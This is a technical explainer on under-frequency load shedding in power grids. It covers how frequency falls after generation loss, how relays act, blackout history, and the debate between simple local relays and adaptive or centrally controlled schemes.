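# Why last-resort grid defenses are kept simple, local and deterministic

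## How a grid loses its balance and what the last automatic defense does

Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) is the automatic disconnection of electricity customers, in stages, as the frequency of a power grid falls. European texts call it low frequency demand disconnection (LFDD). It is meant for the rare occasions when a grid suddenly loses more generation than its reserves can replace. UFLS then disconnects part of the load (the electricity demand on the grid) so that the rest stays supplied. The equipment is simple. A relay in a substation measures the frequency there and opens a circuit breaker when the frequency drops below a value that engineers chose beforehand. Grids in North America, Europe and Australia all rely on such schemes.

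### Why frequency falls

Public grids run on alternating current, at 50 cycles per second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. The frequency comes from the rotation of the big generators in coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric stations. These are synchronous machines, which turn in step with one another and with the voltage on the wires, so the frequency shows how fast they are spinning. The frequency holds steady only while the turbines put in as much power as customers take out.

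When a large power station drops off the grid, customers go on drawing the same power, and for the first moments the remaining turbines deliver no more than they did before. The spinning machines make up the difference from their energy of motion, so they slow down. Engineers call this stored energy inertia and express it as H, the number of seconds for which it could carry the whole load on its own. For individual plants, H ranges from about 2 seconds for hydropower to 7 for gas turbines.

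The speed of the fall follows from H. A deficit of 10% of load drains, every second, as much energy as the full load uses in a tenth of a second. If the store holds five seconds' worth, it shrinks by 2% per second. Because the energy of a spinning mass grows with the square of its speed, a 2% loss of energy is only a 1% loss of speed, and this is where the 2 in the formula for the rate of change of frequency (RoCoF) comes from:

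RoCoF = f0 × deficit / (2H)

Here f0 is the normal frequency and the deficit is a fraction of load. For a 50 Hz grid with H = 5 s and a 10% deficit, the frequency falls at 50 × 0.10 / 10 = 0.5 Hz per second. If nothing else responded, it would reach 49 Hz after two seconds.

The formula gives the starting rate. As the frequency drops, motors slow and draw less power, which slightly reduces the deficit. *Technical background for the Low Frequency Demand Disconnection requirements* (2014), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, put the effect at 2% of load per hertz. At that figure, a 10% deficit would correct itself only after the frequency had fallen 5 Hz, to 45 Hz, and no large grid can fall that far without breaking up.

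Two blackouts show how much inertia matters. Jones, Sibhat and colleagues compare southern California in 2011 with South Australia in 2016 in *A Novel Underfrequency Load-Shedding Solution to Avoid Blackouts* (2025). Each region was importing a little under half of its power when it lost its ties to its neighbors. The frequency fell at 2 to 3 Hz per second in California. In South Australia, where synchronous machines supplied only 18% of generation at the time, the rate peaked at about 6 Hz per second. Solving the formula for the inertia constant H gives roughly 5 to 7 seconds for California and 2 seconds for South Australia. Wind and solar plants connect through power electronics and add little or no conventional inertia, so grids that rely on them heavily tend to have less time to respond.

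### Why power stations cannot ride the fall all the way down

Low frequency is a serious problem because some generators work poorly below their normal speed. According to GE Vernova's *Load Shedding, Load Restoration and Generator Protection*, a relay handbook that Warren New compiled, a 10% reduction in frequency hardly affects hydroelectric plants, but a thermal plant is sensitive to a reduction of even 5%. Its boiler depends on feedwater pumps, coal mills and draft fans driven by electric motors. As the frequency drops, the motors slow down and these machines deliver less, so the boiler makes less steam, the turbine produces less power, and the frequency drops further.

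Low frequency also damages the turbines. Jones and colleagues reproduce a table of damage times for steam turbines at full load on a 60 Hz grid: 90 minutes at 58.8 Hz, 10 minutes at 58.2 Hz and one minute at 57.6 Hz. The damage accumulates over a turbine's life, so owners fit relays that disconnect the unit before it spends much time at these frequencies. North American rules let generators trip immediately at 57 Hz or below. That limit is 5% under the normal frequency, as is the European limit of 47.5 Hz.

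Each generator that disconnects enlarges the deficit and makes the frequency fall faster. On 4 November 2006 the Continental European grid split, and its western part was short 8.9 GW, or 4.7% of its 190 GW load. According to ENTSO-E, the low frequency then tripped another 10.9 GW of generation, more than the original shortfall. The frequency never fell as low as 47.5 Hz, so many of those units disconnected well above that level.

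### The defenses in order

Inertia acts first, with no sensing or command, but it only slows the fall in speed while other defenses respond. The reserves act next, as governors on selected power stations sense the falling speed and open steam or water valves, which takes seconds. ENTSO-E's study assumed 3,000 MW of this primary reserve for all of Continental Europe, against a peak load of 440 GW. That is less than 1% of load, which is enough to cover the loss of a couple of the largest reactors but far too little for a 10% deficit. A deficit that large usually means that the grid has broken apart.

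European law specifies what must happen after the reserves act and before load shedding disconnects ordinary customers. Under Article 15 of the EU's emergency code, generators with spare capacity must raise their output as the frequency drops, and storage plants that are drawing power, such as pumped-hydro stations filling their upper lake, must switch to generating or disconnect. Article 18 adds customers who have agreed to reduce demand. These steps come before load shedding only "where the rate of change of frequency allows it", and there may not be time for them when the frequency falls in two seconds.

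Then UFLS begins. For Continental Europe, the annex to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), as it stood at the end of 2020, sets the start at 49 Hz and the final mandatory level at 48 Hz, with at least six steps to reach it. ENTSO-E had proposed these limits three years before the regulation. The table compares them with the worked case above, assuming that the frequency keeps falling at 0.5 Hz per second and that no defense has any effect.

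| Frequency | What happens in Continental Europe | Time after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 49 Hz | Reserves raise output; pumps stop (at 49.3 Hz, for example); interruptible customers disconnect | 0 to 2 s |
| 49.0 Hz | First stage of UFLS | 2 s |
| 48.0 Hz | Last mandatory stage of UFLS | 4 s |
| 47.5 Hz | Generators no longer have to stay connected | 5 s |

ENTSO-E starts the range at 49 Hz because reserves are meant to cover the first hertz of decline, and starting higher would cut off customers in disturbances that the reserves could have handled. It ends the range at 48 Hz to leave a half-hertz margin in which generators can still run and perhaps recover, and in which a national operator can shed further blocks of its own, for instance if its territory has become an island. Other grids use different thresholds. Great Britain starts at 48.8 Hz, and Ireland's whole mandatory range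 lies between 48.85 and 48.5 Hz. North American utilities typically start just under 59.5 Hz and place the last stage between 58.5 and 58.0 Hz.

### What one relay does

A relay measures an electrical quantity and opens a circuit breaker when that quantity passes a set limit. A typical UFLS relay sits in a distribution substation, where the high-voltage network connects to the feeders, the lines that supply a district or a factory.

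The relay measures frequency from the voltage at that substation. The solid-state model in the General Electric handbook contains a crystal oscillator that emits two million pulses a second, and the relay counts the pulses in one cycle of the grid's voltage. At 60 Hz the count is about 33,330. A lower frequency makes each cycle longer, so the count rises. With a threshold of 59.3 Hz, a count over about 33,730 means the frequency has fallen too far.

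The relay trips only after it measures the frequency below the threshold for three cycles in a row, a twentieth of a second. A single normal cycle resets the count. The relay also checks the voltage and does not trip if the voltage is too low for a reliable frequency reading.

Once the count is complete, the relay sends a trip signal to the circuit breaker, which opens its contacts and interrupts the current. The handbook allows four cycles for the relay and six for the breaker, a sixth of a second in all. In Europe, Article 19 of Regulation (EU) 2016/1388 requires the relay function to act within 150 milliseconds of the frequency reaching the set point. ENTSO-E had recommended 150 milliseconds for the whole sequence, including the breaker, and a maximum of 300.

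The feeder is now dark, and a recovering frequency does not by itself close the breaker again. Under the same European article, installing automatic reconnection requires the transmission operator's authorization. Some utilities have used relays to restore load automatically, but General Electric's engineers warned that reconnecting too much at once could push the frequency back down and start a cycle of shedding and restoring. The Australian Energy Market Operator's *Under Frequency Load Shedding* describes the usual practice in its account of Western Australia. Once the grid is stable, the operator works with the network companies to restore load progressively, as generation and reserves permit.

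Relays at other substations have lower thresholds. Suppose again that the deficit is 10%, ignoring reserves, and that each stage cuts 5% of load, at 49.0 Hz, 48.8 Hz and so on, with breakers opening 0.15 seconds after the frequency reaches the threshold. The frequency reaches 49.0 Hz after 2 seconds and is down to about 48.93 Hz when the first feeders are disconnected. The deficit is now 5%, so the fall slows to 0.25 Hz per second. Half a second later the frequency crosses 48.8 Hz, the second stage opens its breakers, and the fall stops at about 48.76 Hz. The relays set to 48.6 Hz and below never operate. The relays exchange no messages. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so each relay can detect from its own measurement whether the earlier stages were enough.

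### Dependability and security

Protection engineers judge a relay by its dependability, meaning that it acts when needed, and its security, meaning that it doesn't act otherwise. A UFLS relay fails in dependability if it doesn't disconnect load while the grid collapses, and in security if it blacks out a district on a healthy grid.

Security is hard to achieve because a substation can measure a low frequency when the frequency of the grid as a whole is not low. A short circuit on a nearby line distorts the voltage waveform for a few cycles, and a relay that measures frequency by timing the points where the voltage crosses zero may get a false reading. If a substation feeds large industrial motors and its only supply line opens, the motors keep turning for a moment and act as generators. They hold the voltage up as they slow down, so the local frequency falls and the relay trips. When the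 line comes back, the factory stays disconnected until somebody closes the breaker.

These remedies make the relay less dependable. A delay of about 20 cycles, a third of a second on a 60 Hz grid, generally outlasts the motor problem. If frequency is falling at 0.6 Hz per second, it drops another 0.2 Hz during the delay, which a scheme can absorb. At the 6 Hz per second of South Australia, it would drop 2 Hz, more than the entire range in which UFLS operates. Blocking the relay at low voltage has a similar drawback, because voltage usually sags too when a grid is short of generation. The General Electric handbook cautions that too high a blocking level could disable the relay in the emergency for which it was installed. Guidance on delay differs. Jones and colleagues advise some intentional delay on every relay, but no more than security requires, while the European emergency code tells operators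 to avoid any delay beyond the operating time of the relay and breaker.

### How the 1965 blackout spread the practice

Some utilities used under-frequency relays well before the practice became general. The bibliography in the General Electric handbook lists a 1954 symposium with papers on load shedding in the Pacific Northwest and on low-frequency operation in Great Britain. The Northeast blackout of 9 November 1965 led utilities across North America to adopt the relays.

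The Federal Power Commission (1965), then the US regulator of interstate electricity, reported that at 5:16 p.m. a backup relay at the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant on the Niagara River disconnected one of five lines carrying power north toward Toronto. The power shifted to the other four lines, exceeding their relay settings, and all four tripped within about two and a half seconds. Protection engineers call this a failure of security. The plant's output surged south into New York State, and the interconnected network broke up. The blackout covered 80,000 square miles and affected an estimated 30 million people, some for more than half a day.

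After four seconds, only parts of upstate New York and Ontario had lost service. Southern New York and New England held on for another seven to twelve minutes, while operators in the control centers knew that the frequency was falling and their reserves were shrinking. The Commission concluded that without automatic devices, removing load by hand or by remote control might take too long to stop the decline. It recommended only that utilities consider load shedding as part of their emergency procedures, and it left to further expert study whether to rely on automation or on operators with better information and precise criteria.

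The industry adopted automatic load shedding gradually. When a blackout struck the PJM interconnection of Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland in 1967, the network had only limited automatic shedding and could not drop load fast enough to save its generators, according to a Senate hearing record published by govinfo. By the end of the decade, Jones and colleagues recount, utilities across North America had adopted much the same design, which cut a share of total load in several steps at different frequencies, usually after a short delay. A mandatory reliability standard now requires the continent's planning coordinators to maintain such programs, and most if not all of these programs still use the strategy engineers devised after 1965.

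## The case for simple relays that act alone

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid planners, gives the purpose of UFLS in *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* as arresting a falling frequency, helping it recover and providing "last resort system preservation measures". In France, the energy regulator CRE (2019) describes the defense plan of the transmission operator, RTE, as a set of automatic actions, including frequency-based load shedding, for events that develop too fast for people to intervene. Vialis, a French distribution company, explains that this shedding is instantaneous and needs no order because the sensors and automatic devices are in the substations themselves.

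Four arguments support this design. Every relay can detect a shortage from the grid's frequency, without a communication link. There is very little time to act. Nobody knows the exact condition of a collapsing grid. A rule fixed in advance lets many companies agree on who will lose power.

### Frequency as a shared signal

Because frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, a relay needs no information from outside its own substation. The European article *Demand disconnection and demand reconnection* requires the relay to draw its power from the network at the point where it measures frequency.

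Frequency can differ briefly across a grid. ENTSO-E's *Frequency Measurement Requirements and Usage* (2018) includes recordings from the sudden loss of 1,000 MW of generation in Switzerland. The frequency dropped first at a Swiss substation, and the disturbance took about four seconds to reach Turkey. Load-shedding plans assume one frequency for the whole grid. That assumption was harmless in the Swiss case, where the frequency dropped only 0.04 Hz. In a deep fall, a four-second delay would be too long, but by then the grid has usually split into smaller pieces, which the disturbance should cross sooner.

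False readings at a single substation are another exception. ENTSO-E's engineers consider it impossible for a fast-acting device to reliably tell a local jump in frequency from a real, rapid fall. They accept that some relays will trip by mistake and call the effect on the whole system negligible because the jump stays local. The effect is negligible only if each relay controls a small block of load and the relays do not all make the same mistake at once.

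Theory gives further support for acting on local frequency. Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2013), in *Design and Stability of Load-Side Primary Frequency Control in Power Systems*, considered a grid that suddenly runs short and customers who can each reduce their demand at some cost. The cost of every further megawatt rises as a customer cuts more deeply. The cheapest way to cover the shortage solves this problem, where d is the amount that customer j cuts and c is the cost of doing so:

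minimize Σ cⱼ(dⱼ), subject to Σ dⱼ = deficit

The full version also counts the drop in demand as motors slow. In the lowest-cost solution, cutting one more megawatt costs the same for every customer who can still cut more. If it cost less for one of them, shifting part of the cut to that customer would lower the total. Finding this solution directly would seem to require a coordinator who knew every customer's costs.

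Zhao and colleagues proved that customers can share a power shortage at the lowest total cost without communicating. Each customer keeps cutting load until the cost of cutting the next megawatt matches the drop in local frequency, on a suitable scale. As long as the frequencies at two ends of a line differ, the power flow between them changes, which pulls the two frequencies together. Once the grid settles, every customer measures the same frequency, so the next megawatt costs the same for everyone and the total cost is as low as possible. The frequency drop works like a price that all customers can observe on their own supply. For example, if the cost of the next megawatt rises three times as fast for one customer as for another, a drop that makes the first cut 1 MW makes the second cut 3 MW. Together they cover a 4 MW shortage at the lowest cost.

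Their model differs from a grid that needs UFLS in several ways. They assumed small changes in frequency, constant voltages and lines without losses, and they left out the governors that adjust the turbines. A follow-up by Zhao and Low, *Decentralized Primary Frequency Control in Power Networks* (2014), treats generators and loads in one model and describes the earlier model as simplified. In the 2013 proof, customers can cut their use by any amount between fixed limits, but a UFLS breaker can only leave a feeder connected or disconnect it. The frequency also generally settles away from its normal value, so other controls have to restore it.

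They tested the rule in a much more detailed simulation of the New England and New York grid, with 18.2 GW of load and thirty load points that adjusted their demand every quarter of a second. With load control, the frequency dipped less and settled sooner. However, the disturbance was only about 300 MW, or 1.6% of load, and UFLS has to handle deficits several times that size.

The result shows that local frequency can carry enough information for good decisions across a whole grid, at least for small disturbances, but it does not show that staged shedding is optimal. ENTSO-E's 2014 study describes UFLS as a compromise between nearly linear control and a rigid, preset disconnection. In those terms, the stages are steps that roughly follow the smooth response in the model.

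### How little time there is

ENTSO-E recommends that the relay and breaker together take 150 milliseconds, and allows at most 300. Whether that is fast enough depends on the deficit and the inertia. The table applies the RoCoF formula from the previous section to two cases on a 50 Hz grid, as frequency falls from the first stage at 49.0 Hz to 47.5 Hz, where generators may disconnect. It ignores reserves and assumes that no load has yet been shed.

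| | 10% deficit, H = 5 s | 30% deficit, H = 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of fall | 0.5 Hz per second | 3.75 Hz per second |
| Time from 49.0 to 47.5 Hz | 3 s | 0.4 s |
| Fall during 150 ms | 0.08 Hz | 0.56 Hz |
| Fall during 300 ms | 0.15 Hz | 1.13 Hz |

The first case leaves room for delay, but the second leaves hardly any. Suppose a plan cuts 8% of load at each of six thresholds, 0.2 Hz apart, from 49.0 down to 48.0 Hz, which fits the step sizes ENTSO-E recommends. With a 30% deficit, H = 2 s and a delay of 150 milliseconds, the frequency is already at 48.44 Hz when the first feeders disconnect. It stops falling at about 48.15 Hz, a third of a second after passing 49.0 Hz. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, the frequency passes all six thresholds before the first breaker opens and stops falling at about 47.6 Hz, only 0.1 Hz above the level at which generators may disconnect. The plan still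 works, but it leaves no time for anything else. It also cuts far more load than needed, 48% for a 30% deficit, because the later relays have already triggered by the time the earlier cuts take effect.

A person could not act in time in either case. When the British control room orders a disconnection, National Grid ESO's *The Grid Code* (2023) gives the local network company up to two minutes to begin and five minutes to finish.

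More informative measurements also take time. A protection relay needs about 90 to 120 milliseconds to measure frequency, according to ENTSO-E's 2018 paper. RoCoF would show sooner how serious the shortage is, but an accurate value takes about half a second, longer than the whole 0.4 seconds in the second case. Protection can use a shorter measurement of 180 to 240 milliseconds, which is less accurate. According to the 2014 study, local faults can cause false trips of relays that use RoCoF, and only operators that regularly import a lot of power should use them. In southern Italy on 24 August 1994, a fire under a line led to the region's separation from the north, and the frequency then changed by 2 Hz per second or more, according to RTE's 2004 account of past blackouts. That speed probably disabled some of the relays that used RoCoF. The region lost all its generation, and about 4,500 MW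 of customers were without power for two hours or more.

Other kinds of collapse are slower, and grid operators handle those centrally. In western France in January 1987, the voltage took minutes to collapse. According to RTE, the control center restored it by ordering the disconnection of 1,500 MW in Brittany and around Angers. Lefebvre, Bernard and Van Cutsem describe an automatic scheme that Hydro-Québec, which runs the grid in Quebec, built for slow voltage collapse. It averages the voltage at five substations around Montreal, and its main rules wait 6 to 11 seconds before they disconnect anything.

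The time calculation still allows some uses of communication links. Hydro-Québec also has a system that recognizes particular events, such as the loss of certain lines, and immediately sends commands to shed load or disconnect generators. It covers instabilities that develop too fast for a scheme that waits to measure the grid's response. A fast link can therefore be an alternative to local relays, as long as it works.

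RTE recounts that on 18 April 1988, snow and ice on insulators in Quebec caused short circuits that cut off the Churchill Falls power station, which was supplying 3,800 MW, or 18% of the grid's 21,100 MW of demand and exports. The remote load shedding was out of service, and the whole grid collapsed within seconds. Restoring the load took more than eight hours. Engineers repaired the remote shedding overnight, and when a similar fault cut off Churchill Falls the next morning, it saved the grid, though rotating cuts of 600 MW were needed for five hours. The two events are good evidence that centrally commanded shedding can work, and that a grid that depends on it can collapse completely when it is unavailable.

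Hydro-Québec combined the two approaches. *Programmable load shedding-systems* (Lacroix, Cote and Cote, 2001) describes devices that monitor frequency and voltage and shed load on predefined conditions, but can also accept orders from other systems. The broader defense plan similarly separated roles. According to PAC World, one of its principles was that the grid should get through likely events without special automatic schemes, which leaves those schemes for extreme events.

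### Acting without knowing the state of the grid

A controller that calculates the best response needs to know which lines are in service, how much each generator is producing, and how customers' demand will change with voltage and frequency. During a collapse, this information can be wrong or out of date. In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected 50 million people, several control centers had failures in their information systems, according to RTE. The loss of one line in Ohio also disturbed a state estimator, a program that works out the condition of the grid from measurements. The investigators listed the failure to diagnose the grid's condition in real time among the causes. Most of the isolated northern part of the grid went dark, but a few islands survived because of how their generators behaved and because load shedding worked.

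ENTSO-E's 2014 study describes the same difficulty in designing the plan. A real collapse involves local problems such as unstable voltages, generators that trip when they should not, and further splits of the network. Engineers can study these with a more detailed model, but the study warns that the results can be "even more inconsistent" when the parameters and actual configuration of the grid are uncertain. ENTSO-E's engineers therefore represented all of Continental Europe with a single average frequency, one equivalent power station for all the conventional plants, and a simple term for load response. They checked the model against recordings from the split of 4 November 2006 and judged the match realistic.

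This is a reason to distrust a design tuned to the details of a model. It is weaker evidence against a controller that works from live measurements, because the study did not test one. The stronger argument is that a staged scheme works without an estimate of the deficit. It uses closed-loop control, in which each later stage responds to the current frequency, and that frequency already reflects the earlier cuts and any lost generators, failed relays or errors in the demand forecast. Lefebvre and colleagues used the same reasoning for part of the Quebec voltage scheme, which sheds a block of load, measures the result and sheds again if necessary. They argued that this makes the scheme more robust to errors in the models used to design it.

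This feedback can fail when the deficit is large and the breakers are slow. In the time calculation, with a 30% deficit and a slow breaker, all six stages triggered before any of them took effect, so no relay responded to the result of another. The scheme still worked because the total load it shed was large enough.

### Sharing the cuts by agreement

A large grid has many owners, and a shortage in one place affects all of them within seconds. ENTSO-E's first principle for an efficient plan is that load shedding should be spread evenly among transmission operators and within each operator's area. Its second is that all operators should shed load at the same frequencies and in the same steps. Even cuts avoid favoring any country and limit changes in cross-border power flows, which could otherwise trip lines and split the grid further.

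ENTSO-E's engineers asked each national operator in Continental Europe for its relay settings and combined them, leaving out western Ukraine and Albania, which supplied no data. The combined plan shed load at thirteen different frequencies between 49.2 and 47.7 Hz. It cut 13% of the total load at 49.0 Hz and less than 1% at the next step. Spain alone planned to cut 15% of its load at 49.0 Hz. When countries set their relays separately, customers in one can lose power to rescue another whose relays are set to trip at a lower frequency. The engineers proposed that every operator be able to shed 40 to 50% of its reference load, in steps of at most 10%.

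NERC leaves more freedom over the settings and makes the planners responsible for agreeing on them. Planners must identify the parts of the grid that could break away as islands and design their programs for an imbalance of up to 25% of load in each. Where an island crosses several planning areas, the planners can adopt a common design or assess their programs jointly. A planner can also assess the island alone, but if the island fails, the planner must send its neighbors recommended changes. Before finalizing a program, the planner must answer written comments from the utilities that will carry it out. This coordination is possible because the plan is a list of frequencies and amounts that other companies can inspect and simulate.

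Generator owners rely on the same list. National Grid, the British operator, explained in a paper from before 2006 that its requirement for power stations to be able to run between 47 and 52 Hz was tied to the plan for low-frequency relays. If the relays could act at unpredictable frequencies, power stations would have no fixed range to withstand. Hydro-Québec protects the settings of its voltage scheme for a similar reason. Its control center can change how much load each step sheds, but not the thresholds or delays, because changing those would upset the coordination between the steps.

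The parties must also agree on which customers lose power. The British code aims to prevent undue discrimination against any supplier or network company when the operator orders a cut. Each network company must spread the cut as uniformly as possible across its connections to the transmission grid. The code divides demand by location, in blocks of about 5%, because a supplier's customers may live all over the country and the operator would not know which supplier to call for relief in a particular area. In France, a ministerial order of 1990 defines the categories of priority customers, and prefects, the state's local representatives, grant the status. Enedis, a French distributor, assigns its medium-voltage feeders to shedding steps according to this status, but exempts feeders that serve only a power producer, since shedding them would make the shortage worse.

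Sharing power cuts equally does not minimize their total cost. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, customers who can most easily do without power cut their use the most, wherever they are. The researchers note that requiring each area to balance its own supply and demand would leave fewer ways to reduce the cost. Grid operators have accepted some of that cost in return for a rule they can all agree to.

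### What the operators concede

ENTSO-E calls its load-shedding plan a last resort and admits that it can leave the grid in a state that is "not optimal" and, in a few cases, will not prevent a blackout. None of the alternative settings compared in the study did well in every scenario.

RTE describes several of these failures. When Italy separated from the rest of Europe on 28 September 2003, the frequency dropped at once to 49.1 Hz and the voltage collapsed. Small power plants on the distribution networks disconnected, followed by 21 of the 50 main units on the transmission grid. Frequency-based load shedding could not make up for the losses, and the whole country was dark two and a half minutes after the separation. In Egypt in April 1994, shedding cut much less load than planned, and the whole grid collapsed.

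A plan also has a design limit, which NERC sets at an imbalance of 25%. The blackouts in southern California and South Australia each began with a loss nearly twice that size. Larger stages could cover such a loss, but they would overshoot in smaller, more common disturbances.

Operators rarely get to see how well their plans work in a real emergency. An annex to the French decision, also from CRE (2019), records that the last emergency on the French grid was on 4 November 2006, when the first stage of shedding operated. Most of the confidence in these plans therefore has to come from simulations and tests. RTE justifies keeping the plans by arguing that disconnecting a few customers very quickly can avoid losing all of them, and can make it easier to restore power to those cut off by the original fault.

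## The case for adaptive and centrally controlled load shedding

If a fixed scheme's planned steps do not match the deficit, it sheds too little load and the frequency stays low, or it sheds too much and the frequency rises above normal, where generators also disconnect to protect themselves. Engineers who want to change the scheme argue that modern relays and communication links can measure how much generation a grid has lost and shed about that much load.

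### How a fixed scheme sheds the wrong amount

Jones and colleagues calculate how fast the frequency can fall under each North American load-shedding plan before later stages trigger too early. They divide the gap between two thresholds by the time a relay and breaker need to act, which they put at a sixth of a second. The limit is 1.2 Hz per second for the western grid, 1.8 for the Southwest Power Pool in the central United States and 2.4 for Texas. In southern California in 2011, the frequency fell at 2 to 3 Hz per second, about twice the western limit.

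To see what happens above the limit, they simulated a 2,000 MW grid modeled on the New Mexico and Texas network of Xcel Energy, a US utility. The fixed plan cuts 10% of load at each of three frequency thresholds. With no wind power on the grid, losing 430 MW made the frequency fall at 0.84 Hz per second. Two stages cut 400 MW, and the frequency settled at 59.90 Hz. With wind turbines replacing 67% of the conventional generation, nearly the same loss made the frequency fall at 3.47 Hz per second. All three stages operated, cutting 600 MW, and the frequency rose past 64 Hz before settling at 61.9 Hz. That is above the 61.8 Hz at which generators in the eastern United States may disconnect immediately.

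The simulations covered 52 cases, with 13 sizes of loss at four levels of wind power. In 26 of them, the frequency ended more than half a hertz from normal. In ten of those 26, the grid lost more than 600 MW, the most the plan could shed, so larger stages might have helped. In 15 others the plan shed too much, partly because its steps were coarse: on three of the four grids, losing 95 MW triggered a 200 MW stage.

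Engineers have proposed four remedies, each of which leaves less of the rule fixed in advance: recomputing the settings offline, refreshing them during the day, building RoCoF into each relay, and having a central controller calculate the deficit and send trip commands.

### Recomputing the settings offline

The mildest remedy keeps the relays as they are and changes only the numbers in them.

Owonikoko, Elsaadany and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Framework for Selecting Under-frequency Load Shedding Parameters*, treat the choice of settings as an optimization problem. Working at the University of Vermont, they had a computer choose the thresholds, the load in each stage and the substations that shed it, so as to

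minimize γ₁ Σ (largest deviation) + γ₂ Σ (load shed) + γ₃ Σ (final deviation)

A deviation is how far the frequency is from 60 Hz, the sums run over the substations, and the weights γ set how much each term counts. The researchers chose weights of 1, 0.2 and 1, so frequency counts for more than lost load. Their model includes real equipment delays. A relay trips only after the frequency has stayed below the threshold for 300 milliseconds, and the breaker takes another 100.

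The best settings depend on which power stations fail, which nobody knows in advance. The researchers therefore calculated the best settings for six different losses of about 25% and averaged them. They then compared the averaged settings with a conventional North American plan on a standard 39-node test model. The table gives the worst result among the six losses. Distributed generation means small generators, such as rooftop solar, on the local network.

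| Simulated grid | Load shed, fixed plan | Load shed, optimized | Final deviation, fixed plan | Final deviation, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distributed generation | 15.0% | 25.3% | 0.59 Hz | 0.30 Hz |
| With distributed generation | 26.5% | 25.0% | 0.59 Hz | 0.10 Hz |
| With distributed generation and half the inertia | 33.9% | 21.5% | 0.59 Hz | 0.28 Hz |
| With distributed generation, same thresholds as the fixed plan | 26.5% | 25.0% | 0.59 Hz | 0.27 Hz |

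On the grid without distributed generation, the optimized settings shed far more load than the fixed plan because the optimization weights favor a frequency close to 60 Hz. An operator who cared more about keeping customers connected could prefer the fixed plan on that grid. The lowest frequency differed by at most 0.04 Hz between the two, since relay and breaker delays largely determine it.

Most of the benefit comes from knowing where the distributed generation is. A substation with enough solar panels behind it sends power up to the grid, so disconnecting it makes the shortage worse. The optimization leaves such substations connected and picks others where disconnecting each customer relieves the grid more. When the researchers removed the distributed generation and held the thresholds equal, the plans performed about the same. They also tested the averaged settings on the same six losses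 used to design them, with a perfect solar forecast, so the results probably overstate the benefit.

Choosing the scenarios matters as much as optimizing the relay settings. In *Design of UFLS Schemes of Small Isolated Power Systems*, Sigrist (2010) used data mining to select representative operating conditions and failures for the grids of La Palma and Gran Canaria in the Canary Islands, then tuned the relay settings to shed as little load as possible while keeping the grids stable.

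Smaller steps can also bring the amount shed closer to the deficit, without a new calculation for each day. Li, Wu and colleagues propose shedding load in proportion to the drop in frequency, as if the plan had infinitely many stages. In their basic model this rule cannot shed too much. At the lowest point, the frequency has momentarily stopped changing, so supply and demand balance:

deficit = load shed + extra output from reserves + drop in motor demand

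The last two terms are positive, so the load shed must be smaller than the deficit, whatever the inertia. The proof leaves out delays and the frequency threshold above which no shedding should occur. To account for these, the researchers had to let relays trip only while the frequency is falling and add an extra stage in case it stalls at a low level. Operators would also need to shed load in small amounts by disconnecting individual lines, which takes finer control than a breaker for a whole feeder provides. The researchers tested the rule only in simulations, including one that used a simplified model of the grid in China's Shandong province.

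### Refreshing the settings during the day

The amount of load behind a relay changes by the hour, so a stage planned to hold 10% of load may hold more or less when it trips. Jones and colleagues checked this for Xcel's network in October 2023. The third stage held less than 10% of the load in 55 of the month's 744 hours, but the three stages together never held less than 30%. The drift was small there, but it should be larger where rooftop solar supplies much of a feeder's demand at midday.

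A control center can correct the drift by changing which relays are armed, meaning which will trip if the frequency reaches the threshold. Suppose a stage should cut 5% of load, but its feeders carry only 3% because solar panels are supplying part of the demand. The center arms more feeders until the stage again covers 5%. The relays still measure the frequency and trip on their own. The communication link has to work in the hours before the emergency, and if it fails, each relay keeps its last instruction. Hydro-Québec's scheme for slow voltage collapse divides the work in a similar way.

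In *Underfrequency Load Shedding Using Locally Estimated RoCoF of the Center of Inertia*, Sun, Liu and Popov (2021) have the control center estimate the grid's inertia and send it to the relays about once a minute. Each relay uses the latest value to calculate how much load to shed. They consider a minute often enough because large generators connect or disconnect only a few times a day. That holds on an ordinary day, but if the grid breaks into islands, each island's inertia immediately differs from the last value the relays received.

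### Relays that use the rate of fall

The idea of adding RoCoF to the relay is about thirty years old. *An adaptive approach to load shedding and spinning reserve control*, a paper from the mid-1990s by engineers in Riga and Seattle, proposed using frequency and RoCoF together to reset the relays when more than one generator fails. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

deficit = 2H × RoCoF / f0

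The accuracy of the relay's estimate depends on its value of H. Suppose a 50 Hz grid has a true deficit of 10% and H = 3 s. The frequency falls at 50 × 0.10 / 6 = 0.83 Hz per second. If engineers have set the relay for H = 5 s, it calculates a deficit of 2 × 5 × 0.83 / 50 = 16.7% and sheds that much load. The grid now has a surplus of 6.7%, and the frequency rises at about 0.56 Hz per second until something else stops it. If the true H is 5 s and the relay is set for 3 s, it sheds 6% and leaves a deficit of 4%.

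The staged plan from the first section, which sheds 5% of load at 49.0 Hz, another 5% at 48.8 Hz and so on, would shed exactly 10% in the first of these cases. It doesn't need a value for H, but it too could not exactly match a deficit that is not a multiple of 5%.

The problem is worse when a grid splits. Manson, Zweigle and Yedidi (2013), in *Case Study*, describe an oil refinery with 125 MW of its own generation that loses 25 MW of imports, so its frequency falls at 1.25 Hz per second. If the refinery's network has already split in two, the part that loses the 25 MW has half the inertia, and its frequency falls twice as fast. A relay that still uses the original inertia to convert RoCoF to megawatts then sheds 50 MW, twice the amount lost.

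The system also loses the failed generator's inertia, so the inertia value from before the failure is too high. Sun and colleagues calculate that this alone can make the estimated deficit 69% too large, in an extreme case where a generator with an inertia constant of 6 s had supplied 40% of the power. They correct for it by assuming an average inertia for the failed generator.

Measurement noise adds a second error. Suppose a relay can misread the frequency by 0.01 Hz in either direction and compares two readings a tenth of a second apart. RoCoF may then be wrong by up to 0.2 Hz per second, which at H = 5 s is an error of 4% of load. With readings half a second apart, the error falls to 0.8%.

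The formula applies to the average speed of all the generators, weighted by their inertia, which engineers call the center of inertia. A relay, however, measures RoCoF at its own substation. After a sudden loss, the generators swing against one another for several seconds, and the frequency at any one substation oscillates around the average. A relay that measures at the wrong moment in a swing may register a frequency falling much faster or slower than it is across the grid.

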